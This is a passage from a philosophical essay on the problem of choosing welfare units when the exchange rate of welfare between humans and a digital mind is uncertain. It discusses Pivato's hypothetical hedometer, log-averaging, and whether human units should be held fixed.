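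If we keep A's unit fixed, we treat A's loss as equally serious in both cases, so the second case dominates the average because B's gain there is enormous. If we keep B's unit fixed, we treat B's gain as equally large in both cases, so the first case dominates because A's loss there is enormous. These are different beliefs about what is at stake, and we cannot determine from the odds on k which is right.

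We can see what is missing by imagining what Pivato calls a hedometer, an instrument that measures anyone's welfare in standard units. Suppose it would show either that A's unit is 1 and B's is 0.1, or that A's unit is 0.1 and B's is 1. The exchange rate is again 0.1 or 10, but A's average loss is now 2.2 and B's average gain is 2.75, so y is better by a small margin. To average safely, we need beliefs about the size of each unit in each case, not only about the ratio between them. No hedometer exists, and as Pivato says, we could not check whether a supposed hedometer was accurate.

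Averaging the logarithm of the rate avoids the conflict. The average of log 0.1 and log 10 is 0, which corresponds to a rate of 1, whichever unit we use. But the result is no longer an expected amount of welfare, so it needs a separate justification. And because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, even a tiny chance that B has no welfare would reduce B's weight to zero.

The choice of units doesn't affect verdicts that hold for every value of k in a range. If k is certain to lie between 0.1 and 0.7, for example, x has the higher average in A's units, B's units and any others.

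### Should we keep the human unit fixed?

One response is that humans should measure everything in human units. We know from our own experience how bad a pain is, and learning more about how the brain produces it would not make it better or worse. We do not know how much of the same thing a digital mind has. Similarly, a shopper who knows what a pound buys, but not whether a foreign coin is worth 10p or £10, should value the coin in pounds. On this view, A's loss is 4 in both cases and the table's first two rows are correct, so we should choose y.

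The possibility that B has no welfare supports this view. If B has none, its gain is 0 in human units, but the value of a human loss in digital units would be infinite or undefined, because calculating it requires dividing by zero.

However, there may be no single human unit to keep fixed. Suppose we think satisfying a certain human desire is equally likely to matter a quarter as much as a certain human pleasure or four times as much. Whichever of the two we hold fixed, the other's expected value is 2.125 times as great. If a digital mind has desires but no pleasures, our estimate of its welfare therefore depends on whether we measure it against human desires or human pleasures.

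The argument also treats our uncertainty as being only about digital minds. That seems right if we are unsure how strongly B feels something we know well in ourselves. It seems less plausible if we are unsure what makes welfare matter, since the answer could change the importance of A's loss as well as B's gain.

Averages in human units can also depend almost entirely on unlikely cases. If B's unit has a 99 per cent chance of being worth 0.1 of A's and a 1 per cent chance of being worth 1,000, B's average gain is about 50.5. That far exceeds A's loss of 4, although x is almost certainly better. Expected values always give weight to small chances of large stakes, but here the size of the stakes is based on a guess about an exchange rate that nobody knows how to measure.

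Finally, a digital mind could use the same argument to keep its own unit fixed. In our example, the human would then choose y, which is better for the digital mind, and the digital mind would choose x, which is better for the human, even if they agree about the odds on k. A defender can say that they have different evidence, because each knows only its own welfare directly. But if they have to decide together, they still need a way to settle which unit to use.
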